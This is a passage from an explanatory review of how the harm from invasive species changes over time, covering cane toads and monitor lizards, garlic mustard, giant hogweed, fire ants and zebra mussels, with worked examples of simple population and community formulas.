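Such a quick change is consistent with learning, but these observations of wild lizards cannot rule out inheritance. The samples were also small, with 28 usable trials for lace monitors and 43 for yellow-spotted monitors, so some lizards at invaded sites may still eat toads. In an earlier trial, one of ten yellow-spotted monitors from an area with toads ate a toad bait. The team also photographed a yellow-spotted monitor carrying off a road-killed toad where toads had lived for more than 50 years.

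Monitors in areas with toads have not evolved the changes in the sodium–potassium pump that confer resistance. Pettit and colleagues suggest that avoidance may be the reason, since resistance gives no advantage to a lizard that never eats toads. The population then depends on avoidance alone, and a lizard that eats a toad by mistake can still die.

Lace monitors and yellow-spotted monitors changed their feeding behaviour in the same way, but they fared very differently. In *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021) surveyed lace monitors at 21 sites on the east coast and yellow-spotted monitors at 24 sites across the tropical north, using searches on foot and by vehicle and cameras at bait stations. Lace monitors showed no significant drop when toads arrived, although they were scarcer at sites of intermediate invasion age, which the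 team could not explain. Yellow-spotted monitors collapsed and stayed scarce at most of the sites toads had occupied for up to 80 years. Earlier studies had recorded declines of more than 90% in this species.

Toad numbers do not explain the lack of recovery. In the north, toads were most abundant at recently invaded sites, and the team's fitted model implies that older sites had only about 30% as many. Yellow-spotted monitor numbers remained low at older sites, even though there were fewer toads and the monitors there refused the toad legs in the trials.

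The survey was a chronosequence, which compares sites invaded at different times, so the sites may have differed in more than the time since toads arrived. The team accounted for temperature, rainfall and ground cover, and spatial statistics showed no sign that the closeness of some sites had skewed the results. They chose only sites with present or past records of monitors. If this excluded places where monitors had disappeared unrecorded, the true loss would be greater than the survey found.

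Pettit and colleagues suggest that a shortage of other prey worsened and prolonged the toads' impact. Small mammals averaged 1.7 per survey on the east coast but only 0.14 in the north, where cats, farming and changes in fire patterns have probably reduced them. With little else to eat, a yellow-spotted monitor may hunt near water, where toads gather in the dry season. In the few invaded places where the monitor is still common, it has unusual sources of food, such as a fish farm or turtle eggs. But the monitor is also common in north-western areas that toads have not reached, even though the team found few small mammals there. Scarce prey alone therefore does not make the lizard rare, but it could in combination with toads.

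The two species may also learn at different speeds. In earlier trials, every yellow-spotted monitor that had never met toads ate a second toad when researchers offered one, but no lace monitor did. If avoidance is mostly learned, a species that learns slowly loses more young in every generation. Lace monitors also hunt in trees, where toads seldom go.

Each toad probably kills far fewer yellow-spotted monitors than at first, because the lizards now avoid toads. But the lizard population has not made up most of its earlier losses, just as American forest plots have not regained the tree species that disappeared from them.

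### Insects that feed on the invader, and a plant that grows in its shade

Native species can also adapt to exploit an invader. Soapberry bugs pierce fruits with a long beak and eat the seeds inside. Balloon vines from the Americas enclose their seeds in inflated capsules, where bugs with short beaks can't reach them. After two of these vines invaded Australia, native soapberry bugs that fed on them developed longer beaks. *Fitness and Morphology Support Genetic Differentiation Across Different Geographic Scales* (Le Roux, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites an increase in beak length of about 10% by 2004 on one vine, first recorded in 1923, and up to 38% on another that probably arrived between 1600 and 1800.

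In Florida, by contrast, a different soapberry bug spread from a native balloon vine to an introduced Chinese tree with flatter fruits, and its beak became shorter within about 70 years. *Genetic Architecture of Contemporary Adaptation to Biotic Invasions* reports that the difference is heritable, based on crosses and common-garden experiments.

Le Roux and colleagues bred bugs from different host plants over several generations and estimated the heritability of beak length at 0.48. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences of the kind that respond to selection. Biologists use it to predict the change over one generation:

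R = h² × S

Here R is the change in the average from one generation to the next (not the invader's range, as in the earlier formula), h² is heritability, and S is the parents' average minus the whole population's average. If the parents' beaks are on average 0.5 mm longer than the population's, the next generation's should be about 0.24 mm longer. The heritability estimate comes from a glasshouse, and the value may be lower outdoors, where conditions vary more.

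Soapberry bugs are good evidence that native species can evolve within decades, but weaker evidence that an invader's harm declines. A longer beak helps the bug eat the vine's seeds, but does not by itself help native plants growing beneath the vine. If the bugs destroyed enough seeds, they might reduce the vine's abundance, which would lower A rather than E.

Plants can respond to an invader by changing how they reproduce. In Czech grasslands, giant hogweed grows up to 5 metres tall and shades out many native species, but germander speedwell survives beneath it. For *Invasion alters reproduction in a native perennial plant*, Dostál collected speedwell from 23 sites with and without hogweed and grew it in a common garden. Plants from recently invaded, darker sites put more into spreading by shoots and, once he accounted for plant size, less into seeds.

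Speedwell's shift toward spreading by shoots was weaker at sites with older hogweed invasions, where more light reached the ground again. Because the plants grew in the same garden, the differences between them probably reflect evolution over tens of years. Dostál leaves open whether spreading by shoots helps speedwell survive in the shade. It might help if a shortage of pollinators there makes seeds less reliable, or if shoots are better at reaching patches of light. The shift is evidence that speedwell responds to hogweed, but survival and reproduction under hogweed still need to be measured to show whether the response reduces the harm.

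### How prey lose their naivety

A native species is naive if it lacks effective responses to an invader it has no history with. Biologists developed this idea mainly for introduced predators. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* explains that naivety has degrees. A prey animal may fail to recognise a new predator as dangerous, or recognise it but respond in the wrong way, for example by freezing in front of a predator that hunts by smell.

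*When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* argues that naivety cannot last forever, because prey species that avoid extinction must learn and adapt. The argument gives no timetable, and some of the evidence involves very long periods. Bandicoots (small marsupials) on the Australian mainland have a long history with dingoes and avoid domestic dogs, but island bandicoots are naive to dogs, according to *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*

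It is unclear how far experience with one predator protects prey from another. The bandicoot paper cites Pacific island skinks that respond to the smell of Pacific rats, which they have lived with for thousands of years, but not to the smell of ship rats or cats. By contrast, *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites skinks that avoided ship rats on an island where Pacific rats had lived for about 3,000 years.

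Prey can also gain or lose the ability to recognise predators much faster. The same paper cites one case in which prey lost this ability after 130 years of isolation, and another in which prey regained it within one generation when their former predators returned. The second case involved recovering an old defence, which may be easier than developing a new one. Neither case provides a general rate at which prey lose their naivety after an invasion.

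### The race between decline and adaptation

Phillips, Brown and Shine (2004) argue in *Assessing the potential for an evolutionary response to rapid environmental change* that species able to adapt are more likely to persist when their environment changes. But a population may die out before adaptation spreads. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when adaptation halts a decline that would otherwise have ended in extinction.

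Suppose an invader halves a native population of 10,000 animals each generation, and the population cannot recover once it falls below 100, perhaps because the remaining animals cannot find mates. About 156 animals remain after six generations and 78 after seven, so the population can recover only if adaptation stops the decline by generation 6.

Rescue depends first on heritable variation. Suppose 100 animals in a population of 10,000 refuse to eat the invader, pass this trait to all their offspring and exactly replace themselves each generation, while the rest halve in number. The population never falls below 100. If no animals have the trait, the population depends on a new mutation or on immigrants. Conservationists can supply variation by moving animals. *No outbreeding depression in a trial of targeted gene flow* (2020) describes the release of a mixed population of 54 quolls, some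 of which had inherited toad avoidance.

Population size also matters. If the original population were only 1,000, the same 1% would be 10 cautious animals, and the total would fall below 100 by generation 4. A smaller population is also less likely to contain a rare useful variant at all.

Short generations help a native species adapt when the invader kills a fixed share of the population each year. If a population of 10,000 halves every year, it falls below 100 in the seventh year. Yellow-spotted monitors can mature in one year, so they could have about six generations of selection before then. Black snakes, with a generation time of about three years, would have two.

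For a population to adapt, some animals also have to survive first contact. Half the unexposed black snakes and about 40% of the unexposed monitors refused toad when first offered it, so selection could favour cautious animals. But an animal that refuses one toad may still eat the next. If lizards had a 60% chance of eating a toad at each meeting, and every toad they ate was fatal, only 6% would survive three meetings. Small toads improve the odds because a lizard can survive eating one and learn from it.

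Even a successful rescue leaves a population far below its former size. If the 312 survivors in the example increased by 20% each generation, they would need about 19 generations to return to 10,000. A survey during that time would find low numbers even though the natives had already adapted.

Slow growth, however, is unlikely to explain why yellow-spotted monitors have not recovered. Growing at the same 20% per generation, a population that had fallen by 90% would recover in about 13 generations. The oldest invaded sites have had toads for 30 to 80 monitor generations, although this count is based on the shortest known time to maturity, so it may be too high. More probably, something still limits the lizards' survival or breeding, such as scarce prey, cats or occasional deaths from eating toads.

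## How invaders evolve and accumulate natural enemies

An invader's per-capita effect can fall even if no native species adapts. The invader may evolve into a weaker competitor, or pathogens and plant-eating animals may begin to attack it. The best-studied examples are garlic mustard and giant hogweed. Older North American populations of garlic mustard make less of the toxins thought to harm their neighbours, and native plants in Czech grasslands recovered about 30 years after hogweed arrived. But researchers dispute what garlic mustard's toxins do, and hogweed also became sparser, so its per-capita effect may not have fallen. Several other invasive plants have shown no similar decline.

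### When a toxin stops paying

Garlic mustard, a Eurasian herb of the cabbage family, has spread through woodland in the northeastern and midwestern United States. Many plants there get water and nutrients from mycorrhizal fungi, which live in their roots and receive sugars in return. Garlic mustard doesn't need these fungi, and many ecologists believe it kills them. Like other plants in its family, it produces pungent compounds called glucosinolates, which are thought to leach into the soil and poison the fungi.

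*Invasive Plant Suppresses the Growth of Native Tree Seedlings* reports that sugar maple, red maple and white ash grew more slowly in soil from sites invaded by garlic mustard, and their roots contained almost no mycorrhizal fungi. Seedlings in sterilised soil did about as badly. This suggests that garlic mustard harms the trees by removing the fungi, not by poisoning the trees directly.

Making a toxin uses resources that a plant could spend on growth or seeds. Suppose it costs a plant 10% of its seeds, while weakening its neighbours would gain it 30% if all of them were native. If a share p of the neighbours are native, the net change in seed output is

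0.3p − 0.1

which is positive only if natives make up more than a third of the neighbours. At the front of an invasion, where almost every neighbour is native, toxic plants leave more offspring. In an old stand, most neighbours are other garlic mustard plants that do not need the fungi, so toxic plants leave fewer offspring and toxin production should fall over the generations. But if natives return and again make up more than a third of the neighbours, the toxin pays once more. This argument therefore predicts a lower level of toxin, not its disappearance.

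Selection of this kind seems to act on garlic mustard. In *Soil-mediated eco-evolutionary feedbacks in the invasive plant Alliaria petiolata*, Evans and colleagues (2016) found that selection favoured sinigrin, one of the plant's glucosinolates, when garlic mustard competed with other species, but disfavoured it when garlic mustard competed with its own kind. Populations with more sinigrin in their seedlings' roots were also denser and grew faster, because more plants survived the seedling stage and the summer. Less sinigrin could therefore lower both the invader's abundance and its per-capita effect.

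### Garlic mustard in old and young populations

Lankau, Nuzzo and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary limits ameliorate the negative impact of an invasive plant*, tested whether toxin levels had fallen. They collected seeds from 44 places in the eastern United States, estimated each population's age from 140 years of herbarium records, and grew the seeds in a greenhouse. Plants from populations more than 30 years old produced less glucosinolate than those from populations less than 20 years old, according to the University of Illinois, where Lankau worked.

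Because the plants were grown in a common garden, the difference in toxin levels was probably inherited. The team's genetic evidence suggested that natural selection caused it, rather than chance low toxin levels in the plants that founded the older populations.

To measure the effect on natives, the team grew garlic mustard in soil from native woodland, removed it, and planted native trees in the same soil. The trees did best in pots that had held garlic mustard from older populations. This experiment comes close to testing the per-capita effect.

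The team also looked for recovery in the wild, using a state programme that surveys Illinois plants every five years. Between the first round (1997 to 2001) and the second (2002 to 2007), garlic mustard's growth had slowed in older populations and native plants were becoming more abundant. The survey cannot separate the contribution of weaker toxins to that recovery from that of the invader's slower growth.

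Natives may recover partly because the invader becomes less abundant. In *Residence time determines invasiveness and performance of garlic mustard*, Blossey, Nuzzo and colleagues (2020) recorded declines in garlic mustard at permanent monitoring sites. At most of the sites the population growth rate fell below 1, meaning each generation was smaller than the last. They suggest that harmful changes in the soil may be responsible.

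Where garlic mustard persists, it can still harm native plants. *Sabotage in the understory* (Perkowski 2026) reports measurements of 65 trillium and false Solomon's seal plants near Pittsburgh, in an experiment that has compared plots with and without garlic mustard since 2006. Both species photosynthesised less where garlic mustard grew. Trillium showed signs of nutrient stress and false Solomon's seal showed signs of water stress, as one would expect if they had lost their fungi. The effects were much stronger after the tree canopy closed, so a single visit in early spring would have underestimated them. The measurements do not show whether the harm was greater twenty years ago.

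### Doubts about the toxin explanation

Robert Colautti's laboratory set out to find the genes behind garlic mustard's glucosinolates and came to doubt that these compounds suppress competitors. For *Direct and indirect fitness effects of competition limit evolution of allelopathy in an invading plant* (2023), Honor, Marcellus and Colautti grew 23 families of garlic mustard from across eastern North America. They grew each plant alone, with another garlic mustard, or with a sugar maple sapling, in soil from a habitat garlic mustard had not invaded.

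Garlic mustard families with an inherited tendency to invest more in glucosinolates relative to chlorophyll competed less well, and the maples beside them grew better. Selection therefore acted against glucosinolates when the plants competed with another species, the opposite of what Evans and colleagues had found. In *Glucosinolates are probably not novel weapons that promote invasion by Alliaria petiolata*, Colautti (2025) adds that the maples grew well beside live garlic mustard, whereas an earlier study had reported that a single seedling cut maple growth by more than 75%. He concludes that glucosinolates mainly defend the plant.

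This experiment used only one native species and was not designed to compare old populations with young ones, so it does not overturn the finding that trees grow better in soil that garlic mustard from older populations has occupied. It does cast doubt on glucosinolates as the reason. Another compound could be involved. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* (Vestergård, Rønn and Ekelund, 2015) attributes the death of the fungi to flavonoids from garlic mustard's roots. Earlier studies in the Pittsburgh experiment also found less fungus in soil and roots where garlic mustard grew, so the plant probably does suppress fungi in at least some woods, whichever compound is responsible.

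Even if garlic mustard has evolved to be milder, invasive plants in general show no consistent trend of that kind. *Effect of residence time on trait evolution in invasive plants* (2024), a meta-analysis, tested the prediction that growth, competitive ability and dispersal decline as an invasion ages. Growth increased with time, while most other traits changed in no consistent direction. The paper suggests that crowding by their own kind may favour larger plants in old stands. Crowding is also thought to make toxins less beneficial to the plants that produce them, so it could favour plants that are larger but less toxic. There is therefore no single evolutionary explanation for the weaker competition from older invasions in the pot experiments of Iacarella and colleagues.

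### Enemy release and its end

A plant that arrives on a new continent as seed usually leaves behind most of the insects, fungi and other organisms that attacked it at home. The enemy release hypothesis holds that this escape helps some invaders spread. Black cherry, a North American tree that is invasive in Europe, is an example. Sterilising soil from its home range made seedlings grow better, while sterilising European soil made them grow worse. According to Vestergård and colleagues, root-rotting *Pythium* from North America reduced the seedlings' growth by 19 to 45% compared with *Pythium* from Europe.

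Escape from enemies does not explain every invasion. European dune grass suffers less from soil organisms in South Africa than in Europe. In California it suffers about as much as in Europe, but it has spread anyway.

The advantage may not last. Enemies from the home range can arrive with later shipments, and local organisms can evolve to attack the newcomer. In the soil, this build-up is one form of plant–soil feedback, the effect on a plant's growth of changes that it has caused in the soil. To measure the part due to living organisms, Holden, Salimbayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Vegetative growth drives the negative effects of an invasive species*, divided a plant's biomass in live soil by its biomass in sterilised soil and took the natural logarithm:

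PSF = ln(biomass in live soil / biomass in sterilised soil)

If a plant reaches 8 grams in live soil and 10 grams in sterilised soil, the feedback is ln(0.8), or −0.22. A negative value means soil organisms do the plant more harm than good. If the value becomes more negative as an invasion ages, the invader is losing whatever advantage it had.

An invader's impact grows if it accumulates enemies that hurt natives more than they hurt the invader. *When the novelty wears off* (2025) reports recent evidence that invasive plants often accumulate generalist enemies, which attack many species. The tropical shrub *Chromolaena odorata*, for example, encourages strains of the fungus *Fusarium* that cause disease in native plants, and this may have increased the shrub's impact.

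### Giant hogweed after thirty years

For *The impact of an invasive plant changes over time* (2013), Dostál and four colleagues surveyed 24 grasslands in the western Czech Republic that giant hogweed had occupied for 11 to 48 years. The invasion at first reduced the number of native species and the productivity of native plants, but both tended to recover after about 30 years.

The team then grew hogweed in a common garden, in soil mixed with small amounts of soil from the invaded grasslands. When the added soil came from older invasions, hogweed survived less often, grew less and competed less strongly. This pattern disappeared when the team sterilised the soil, as Dostál reports in *Coexistence of competitors mediated by plant soil feedbacks*. If the cause were that hogweed had used up nutrients at the older sites, it should have grown poorly in soil from those sites even after sterilisation.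 The most likely cause is therefore living organisms, probably pathogens.

The test does not show which organisms were involved, or whether they had become more numerous or more harmful to hogweed. Dostál suggests that native species suffered badly at first because competition acts much faster than pathogens accumulate.

Hogweed is often cited as an invader whose impact fades, but its cover fell throughout the period surveyed, so it is not a clear example of impact declining while abundance stays high. The garden experiment suggests that the per-capita effect fell too, but the field survey cannot separate this from the fall in cover. Natives may have returned mainly because less hogweed was shading them. The survey was also a chronosequence, which compares sites invaded at different times, so differences between sites could be mistaken for changes over time.

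### Other plants with worsening soil

Soil feedback also worsens with time for invaders other than hogweed. Vestergård and colleagues cite a study by Diez and colleagues (2010) of 12 invasive plants in New Zealand, in which negative feedback was stronger for species that had been established longer. Diez and colleagues suggested that enemies had accumulated in the soil. The sample is small, and early arrivals may differ from later ones for other reasons.

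A comparison within one species avoids that problem. In *Invader soil conditioning impacts invader and native plant performance*, the weed *Oncosiphon* grew better in live soil from uninvaded ground than in sterilised soil. It grew worse in live soil than in sterilised soil when the live soil came from dense stands or from the place where the invasion began, and the feedback was about equally negative for both. Further years may therefore add little to the negative feedback once a stand is dense, and the number of plants may matter as much as how long they have been there.

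In *Declining survival across invasion history for Microstegium vimineum*, Cunard and Lankau (2017) studied the field survival of Japanese stiltgrass (*Microstegium*), an annual that forms dense carpets in eastern American forests. At 12 sites with estimated invasion ages of 11 to 49 years, they marked five plants in each of 88 small plots in spring and returned in autumn to see which were alive.

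Survival fell as invasions aged where the grass was sparse, but did not change where it was dense. The researchers had expected survival in crowded plots to worsen with age, which would thin the carpets and make room for natives. A species that survives poorly when it is sparse has trouble recovering from losses, so clearing the grass may work better at old sites than at new ones. The results give little reason to expect the dense carpets to thin without clearing.

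The fungi in the grass's roots also differed with the age of the invasion, but Cunard and Lankau did not show that the fungi caused the deaths. They estimated the ages from a map of herbarium records, and their estimates have a typical error of about 16 years, which is large for sites that differ in age by at most 38 years. They did not measure harm to native plants.

### Smooth brome and the limits of soil feedback

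A negative soil feedback measured in pots may make little difference in a field. Smooth brome, a Eurasian grass that Canadian farmers planted as forage in the late 1800s, now invades prairie. Holden and colleagues combined a greenhouse experiment with six years of records of the grass advancing along marked lines on two Alberta ranches. They took soil from 136 plots invaded for different lengths of time, up to about 22 years, and grew brome in live and sterilised samples from each.

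Brome's soil feedback did not change with time since invasion. Where non-living soil conditions were worse for brome, it produced slightly more stems in the field and about the same mass of shoots. Plots that brome had occupied for longer contained fewer other plant species and less of their biomass. Holden and colleagues conclude that the grass's growth itself drives the harm and that soil feedback is too weak to stop it.

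The oldest brome plots, at 22 years, were younger than the hogweed sites where native species recovered. If pathogens need 30 years to build up, they would not yet have done so in these plots. The brome results therefore rule out a quick recovery, but natives could still recover later.

### Do native communities learn to resist?

Native plants could also reduce an invader's numbers if they adapt over centuries to compete with it more strongly. Brendel, Schurr and Sheppard (2023), in *Alien plant fitness is limited by functional trade‐offs*, tested this with 40 annual species of the daisy family that had been in Germany for between 32 and about 12,000 years, the oldest of which count as native.

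Researchers sowed each daisy species alone, among 12 German grassland plants, and among 12 closely related North American prairie plants that had never grown alongside it. If plants become better at resisting an introduced species the longer they live with it, the German plants should have suppressed long-established species more than recent arrivals, and the prairie plants should have shown no such trend. After two years, the two communities had suppressed the daisies to a similar degree, with no sign that resistance had built up over time.

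The prairie plants were a crucial control because an earlier result had two possible explanations. Sheppard and Schurr had found that a native community suppressed long-established species more than recent arrivals. The native plants may have had more experience with the long-established species, or those species might have been weaker competitors to begin with. Many of the oldest introductions are farm weeds that grow after the crop has stopped competing with them.

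Brendel and colleagues tested only competition, so their result does not rule out a build-up of insects or disease. They also measured biotic resistance, which is the effect of natives on newcomers, rather than the effect of newcomers on natives.

*Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) combined 240 experiments. On average, non-native plants performed 0.77 standard deviations worse where native species were present or more diverse. Competition had the strongest effect, followed by herbivores and other enemies above ground. Soil enemies had no consistent effect in the 35 studies that tested them, so what happened to hogweed may be unusual.

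Resistance also varied with the time since a species first reached the region, weakening at first and strengthening again only after about 200 years. The evidence for this U-shaped pattern is borderline, with two tests of the curve giving p-values of 0.051 and 0.048. The average species had been present for 146 years, so the evidence for later strengthening comes from the longer-established species. The analysis also compares different species rather than following one species for centuries.

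To explain why resistance might weaken first, Sheppard and colleagues modelled invaders and the native enemies that attack them:

Iᵢ′ = rᵢIᵢ(1 − Iᵢ/K) − Σⱼ aⱼIᵢNⱼ

Nⱼ′ = c Σᵢ aⱼIᵢNⱼ − mNⱼ

Here I is the density of each type of invader, not its impact, and N is the density of each type of enemy. A prime marks a rate of change. Invading plants grow at rate r up to a limit K, and enemies attack them at rate a. Enemies convert what they eat into offspring with efficiency c and die at rate m. The model starts with 30 types of each, and the types that do best become more common.

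At first the invaders increase quickly and the fastest-growing types take over, so they become harder to resist. Enemies that attack more effectively then spread, but more slowly. The second equation gives the eventual result. An enemy's numbers stop changing when c × a × (total invader density) = m, so

total invader density = m / (c × a)

If selection doubles the attack rate from 0.5 to 1, the invader's density halves. In this model, natives benefit only from the fall in the invader's abundance, A, and not from any change in its per-capita effect.

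The model shows that this course is possible, but its time units are arbitrary, so it does not predict the 200 years. It also represents resistance from natural enemies, whereas competition was the strongest source of resistance in the experiments.

### When the decline reverses

Enemies that accumulate on an invader also select for stronger defences. Sheppard and colleagues cite research that found native herbivores in Europe attacked Himalayan balsam more over time, and that populations up to 85 years old had evolved greater resistance to these herbivores. The University of Georgia's *Study provides first evidence of coevolution between invasive, native species* reports that some native clearweed has evolved resistance to garlic mustard, an invader that appears to be evolving in response.

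Wild parsnip, a European plant, lost some of its chemical defences in North America and then regained them. It makes furanocoumarins, which are toxic to many insects. In *Increase in toxicity of an invasive weed after reassociation with its coevolved herbivore* (2005), Zangerl and Berenbaum compared herbarium specimens collected over about 150 years. Early North American plants, which grew without the parsnip webworm, contained less of these toxins than European plants did. Toxin levels rose after this European caterpillar reached North America in the nineteenth century. The rise shows that an invader can regain a defence that takes energy to make when it becomes useful again, but it does not directly measure harm to native plants, because the toxins protect parsnip from insects.

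In 1950, people released myxoma virus in Australia to control the invasive European rabbit. The first strain killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Within a few years, less lethal strains had become more common, because infected rabbits that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up and spread the virus. The rabbits also evolved resistance.

Biologists long used this history as the standard example of a disease becoming milder. But as rabbits became more resistant, selection favoured viruses that could overcome their defences. In *Next step in the ongoing arms race between myxoma virus and wild rabbits in Australia is a novel disease phenotype* (2017), Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues infected laboratory rabbits, which had no evolved resistance, with viruses collected in the 1990s. Some of these viruses suppressed the immune system so severely that the rabbits died in a state resembling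 septic shock. Native plants had suffered more while the disease was milder, because more rabbits survived to graze on them.

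## How invaded communities reassemble

An invaded community can regain its former number of species without regaining the same species. Ecologists call a change in which species live together, and in what numbers, community reassembly, and whether it counts as recovery depends on what they measure. At a Texas field station, the number of ant species in traps returned to its earlier level, but the invading fire ants had declined by about four-fifths and a native relative had almost disappeared. In the Hudson River, small native clams recovered although zebra mussels stayed numerous, while larger native mussels kept disappearing. At Hawaiian sites invaded by African grass, nitrogen cycling slowed to its earlier rate, but the native trees seemed unlikely to return without help.

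### Three meanings of recovery

An invaded community recovers most fully when the same species return in similar numbers. Sometimes different species take over the roles of those that disappeared, such as pollinating flowers or eating seeds. Sometimes only a total recovers, such as the number of species or the combined weight of the plants.

Suppose an invader eliminates 8 of a meadow's 20 native plant species, and 8 others later move in. The number of species has recovered completely, but only 12 of the original 20 still live there. The newcomers also may not do what the lost plants did. If the meadow lost all its early-flowering plants and the newcomers flower in summer, bees will still find little food there in spring.

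The Jaccard index puts a number on this turnover. It divides the number of species present in both of two surveys by the number present in either:

J = a / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of species in both surveys, b the number only in the earlier one, and c the number only in the later one. The index is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they share no species. For the meadow it is 12 / (12 + 8 + 8), or 0.43, although the number of species has not changed.

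### Fire ants at a Texas field station

The red imported fire ant, a South American species, reached Brackenridge Field Laboratory in Austin around 1980 and spread through the 32-hectare reserve by 18 to 35 metres a year. In the late 1980s, Porter and Savignano (1990) compared the invaded part of the reserve with the part still free of fire ants. Morrison (2002), in *Long-term impacts of an arthropod-community invasion by the imported fire ant*, repeated their survey in 1999, twelve years after their main sampling and about nineteen years after the ant's arrival.

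Porter and Savignano sampled ants with baits of dead cricket and sugar water, and with pitfall traps, which are jars sunk to the rim in the soil. With equal effort in each area, they found 32 ant species in the area without fire ants and 16, including the fire ant, in the invaded area. In the invaded area, fire ants were at 94.5% of the baits and made up 99.6% of the ants in the traps. They were so numerous that the invaded area had more than ten times as many ants in total as the uninvaded area.

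By 1999 fire ants had reached all the survey sites. Morrison placed traps and baits as close as he could to the original positions and compared his catch with the 1987 data. The number of ant species, the number of native ants in traps, and an index of ant diversity no longer differed significantly from those at the uninvaded sites in 1987. Fire ants were still the most common ant, but they were at only about 40% of the baits and made up less than a third of the trapped ants.

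Fire ants had become much less abundant. At the five trapping sites they already occupied in 1987, the catch of fire ants fell from 4,577 to 499. At the other five, which they had since reached, it rose from 14 to 354. Across all ten sites, the catch fell by 81%. This large drop in A, in the formula I = R × A × E, could explain the natives' return without any change in E. If losses are proportional to fire ant numbers, the first five sites would have only about a tenth of their original loss, which a comparison of so few sites could easily miss.

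The second group of five sites allows a direct comparison of the same ground before and after invasion. Overall species richness and diversity there were not significantly lower in 1999, but the abundance of individual species had changed. At the baits, only the fire ant had become more common, and six other ant species had become significantly scarcer. In the traps, five other species had increased and four had decreased.

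Morrison also compared lists of every ant species known from the reserve. Collectors had recorded 57 before 1989, and he found 49 in 1999, which is 86% of the earlier total. The two lists shared 42 species. He did not find 15 of the earlier species, and he found seven new ones. The Jaccard index is 42 / (42 + 15 + 7), or 0.66.

That figure probably exaggerates the turnover. All seven new species were rare or hard to find, as were several of the missing ones, so collectors may have overlooked them in one period or the other. The earlier list also drew on more years of collecting by more people, and some of its species may have died out before fire ants arrived. But *Pheidole lamia*, which Porter and Savignano had caught with both traps and baits, was missing in 1999 even though it was fairly common elsewhere around Austin.

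The clearest loss was *Solenopsis geminata*, a native fire ant. By 1999 the imported species had displaced it across the reserve, except for about 12 colonies in one isolated area. The two ants are closely related and may eat similar food and affect other insects in similar ways. If so, the invader has taken over the native's role, and the community may work much as it did before, even though the native ant has not recovered.

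The catches from the two surveys may also not be directly comparable. The traps caught far more of nearly everything in 1999, including at sites that had been free of fire ants in 1987. At those sites, the average catch per site rose from 4.4 to 44.4 for beetles and from 4.2 to 42.2 for spiders. Rainfall before the two surveys was similar, but Morrison had left out the plastic liners used in 1987 and acknowledged that this could have affected the catch. If his traps caught a larger share of passing insects, an unchanged catch of native ants would mean there were fewer of them than before the invasion. The 1999 survey had no uninvaded sites left to check this against.

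Nobody knows why the fire ants declined. They may have depleted their own food supply, or natural enemies may have begun to limit their numbers. A parasite known to limit fire ant colonies was found at the reserve in 2000. Managers had applied a pesticide in 1988, but fire ants usually rebound from such treatment within one or two years. Morrison warned against concluding that the harm from invasive ants disappears with time, and noted that more disturbed places might not see the same decline.

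### Fewer native ants in southern China

In *Thermal asymmetry and density-dependent behavioural shifts drive competitive displacement*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) found native ants still depleted in disturbed places. They studied two invaders that arrived in southern China this century, the imported fire ant and the little fire ant. In August 2024 they surveyed 48 plots in the urban green spaces of Shantou. Plots with only the imported fire ant had far fewer native ants, and fewer native species, than plots with neither invader. Plots with only the little fire ant had almost no native ants.

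The team then followed ten plots on farmland and wasteland in Enping for a year. Plots with imported fire ants again had fewer native species than uninvaded ones. Over the year, the native species in the invaded plots showed no significant recovery or decline. But there were only three invaded plots, and the team compared the first and last surveys with a rank-sum test, which cannot give a p-value below 0.1 for three values against three, so no change, however large, could have been significant.

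The evidence that fire ants caused the shortage is weaker than the difference between plots suggests. The Shantou survey included only three uninvaded plots. In Enping, fire ant numbers had no significant effect on native ants in a statistical model that accounted for weather and the other invader. Chen and colleagues suggest that fire ants there may have been too scarce to have their usual effect. The plots may also have differed before the invasion.

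Comparisons between sites can also understate an invader's impact. Morrison and Porter (2003), in *Positive association between densities of the red imported fire ant, Solenopsis invicta*, found 37 other ant species living alongside fire ants across 45 sites, and sites with more fire ants tended to have a greater diversity of ants and other arthropods. They suggest that another factor, such as site productivity, regulates both. A productive site could then have more native ants than an unproductive one even if fire ants were reducing their numbers at both.

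The Chinese and Texan results therefore do not directly contradict each other. Morrison returned to a managed reserve where fire ants had passed their peak. Chen and colleagues compared disturbed plots over a single year, and some of the invasions they studied may have been younger than the Texan one was in 1999. Native ants in China might still recover, but there is no sign of this in the data so far.

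A decline in one invader does not necessarily help native ants, judging by the two Enping plots with both invaders. From June 2025, the little fire ant almost entirely displaced the imported fire ant there, and native ants became scarcer. In Shantou, by contrast, plots with both invaders had about as many native ants as plots with the imported fire ant alone. The team proposes that the two invaders at first hold each other back, which gives native ants some protection until the little fire ant displaces the imported fire ant. Two plots are too few to establish this sequence, but if it is typical, poisoning only the imported fire ant could leave native ants worse off by removing a competitor of the more harmful little fire ant.

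### Zebra mussels in the Hudson River

In Texas, the invader declined before or while the natives returned. The Hudson River is a better place to look for recovery alongside an abundant invader, because ecologists have monitored it since before zebra mussels appeared in 1991. Strayer reports in *Zebra mussels losing their grip; Hudson River ecosystem rebounding* that by the end of 1992 the mussels outweighed all the river's other animals combined. They filtered a volume of water equal to the whole river every one or two days.

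The mussels compete with other animals to eat phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in the water. *Effects of an invasive bivalve on the zooplankton community* reports that phytoplankton biomass fell by 80 to 90%. Zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift with the algae, declined too, and the smallest kinds became scarce.

Strayer, Cid and Malcom (2010) found in *Long-term changes in a population of an invasive bivalve and its effects* that the densities of nearly all animals on the river bed in deep water fell by 80 to 99%. These animals began to recover after about eight years and were approaching their earlier densities by the time of the report. Those near the shore showed neither the decline nor the recovery. *Has the Hudson River fish community recovered from the zebra mussel invasion* reports a smaller initial loss for the deepwater animals, about half of their biomass, and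 a similar rise in zooplankton towards earlier levels. These are group totals, which could return to earlier levels even if some species did not.

After zebra mussels invaded, all populations of native clams and mussels had fallen to between 0 and 35% of their former density by 2000. Strayer, Malcom and Cid (2009), in *Recovery(?) of native bivalves following the zebra mussel invasion*, reported that the declines stopped or reversed that year. With nine more years of data, Strayer and Malcom (2018), in *Long-term responses of native bivalves (Unionidae and Sphaeriidae) to a Dreissena invasion*, found that only the small fingernail clams had returned to their earlier density.

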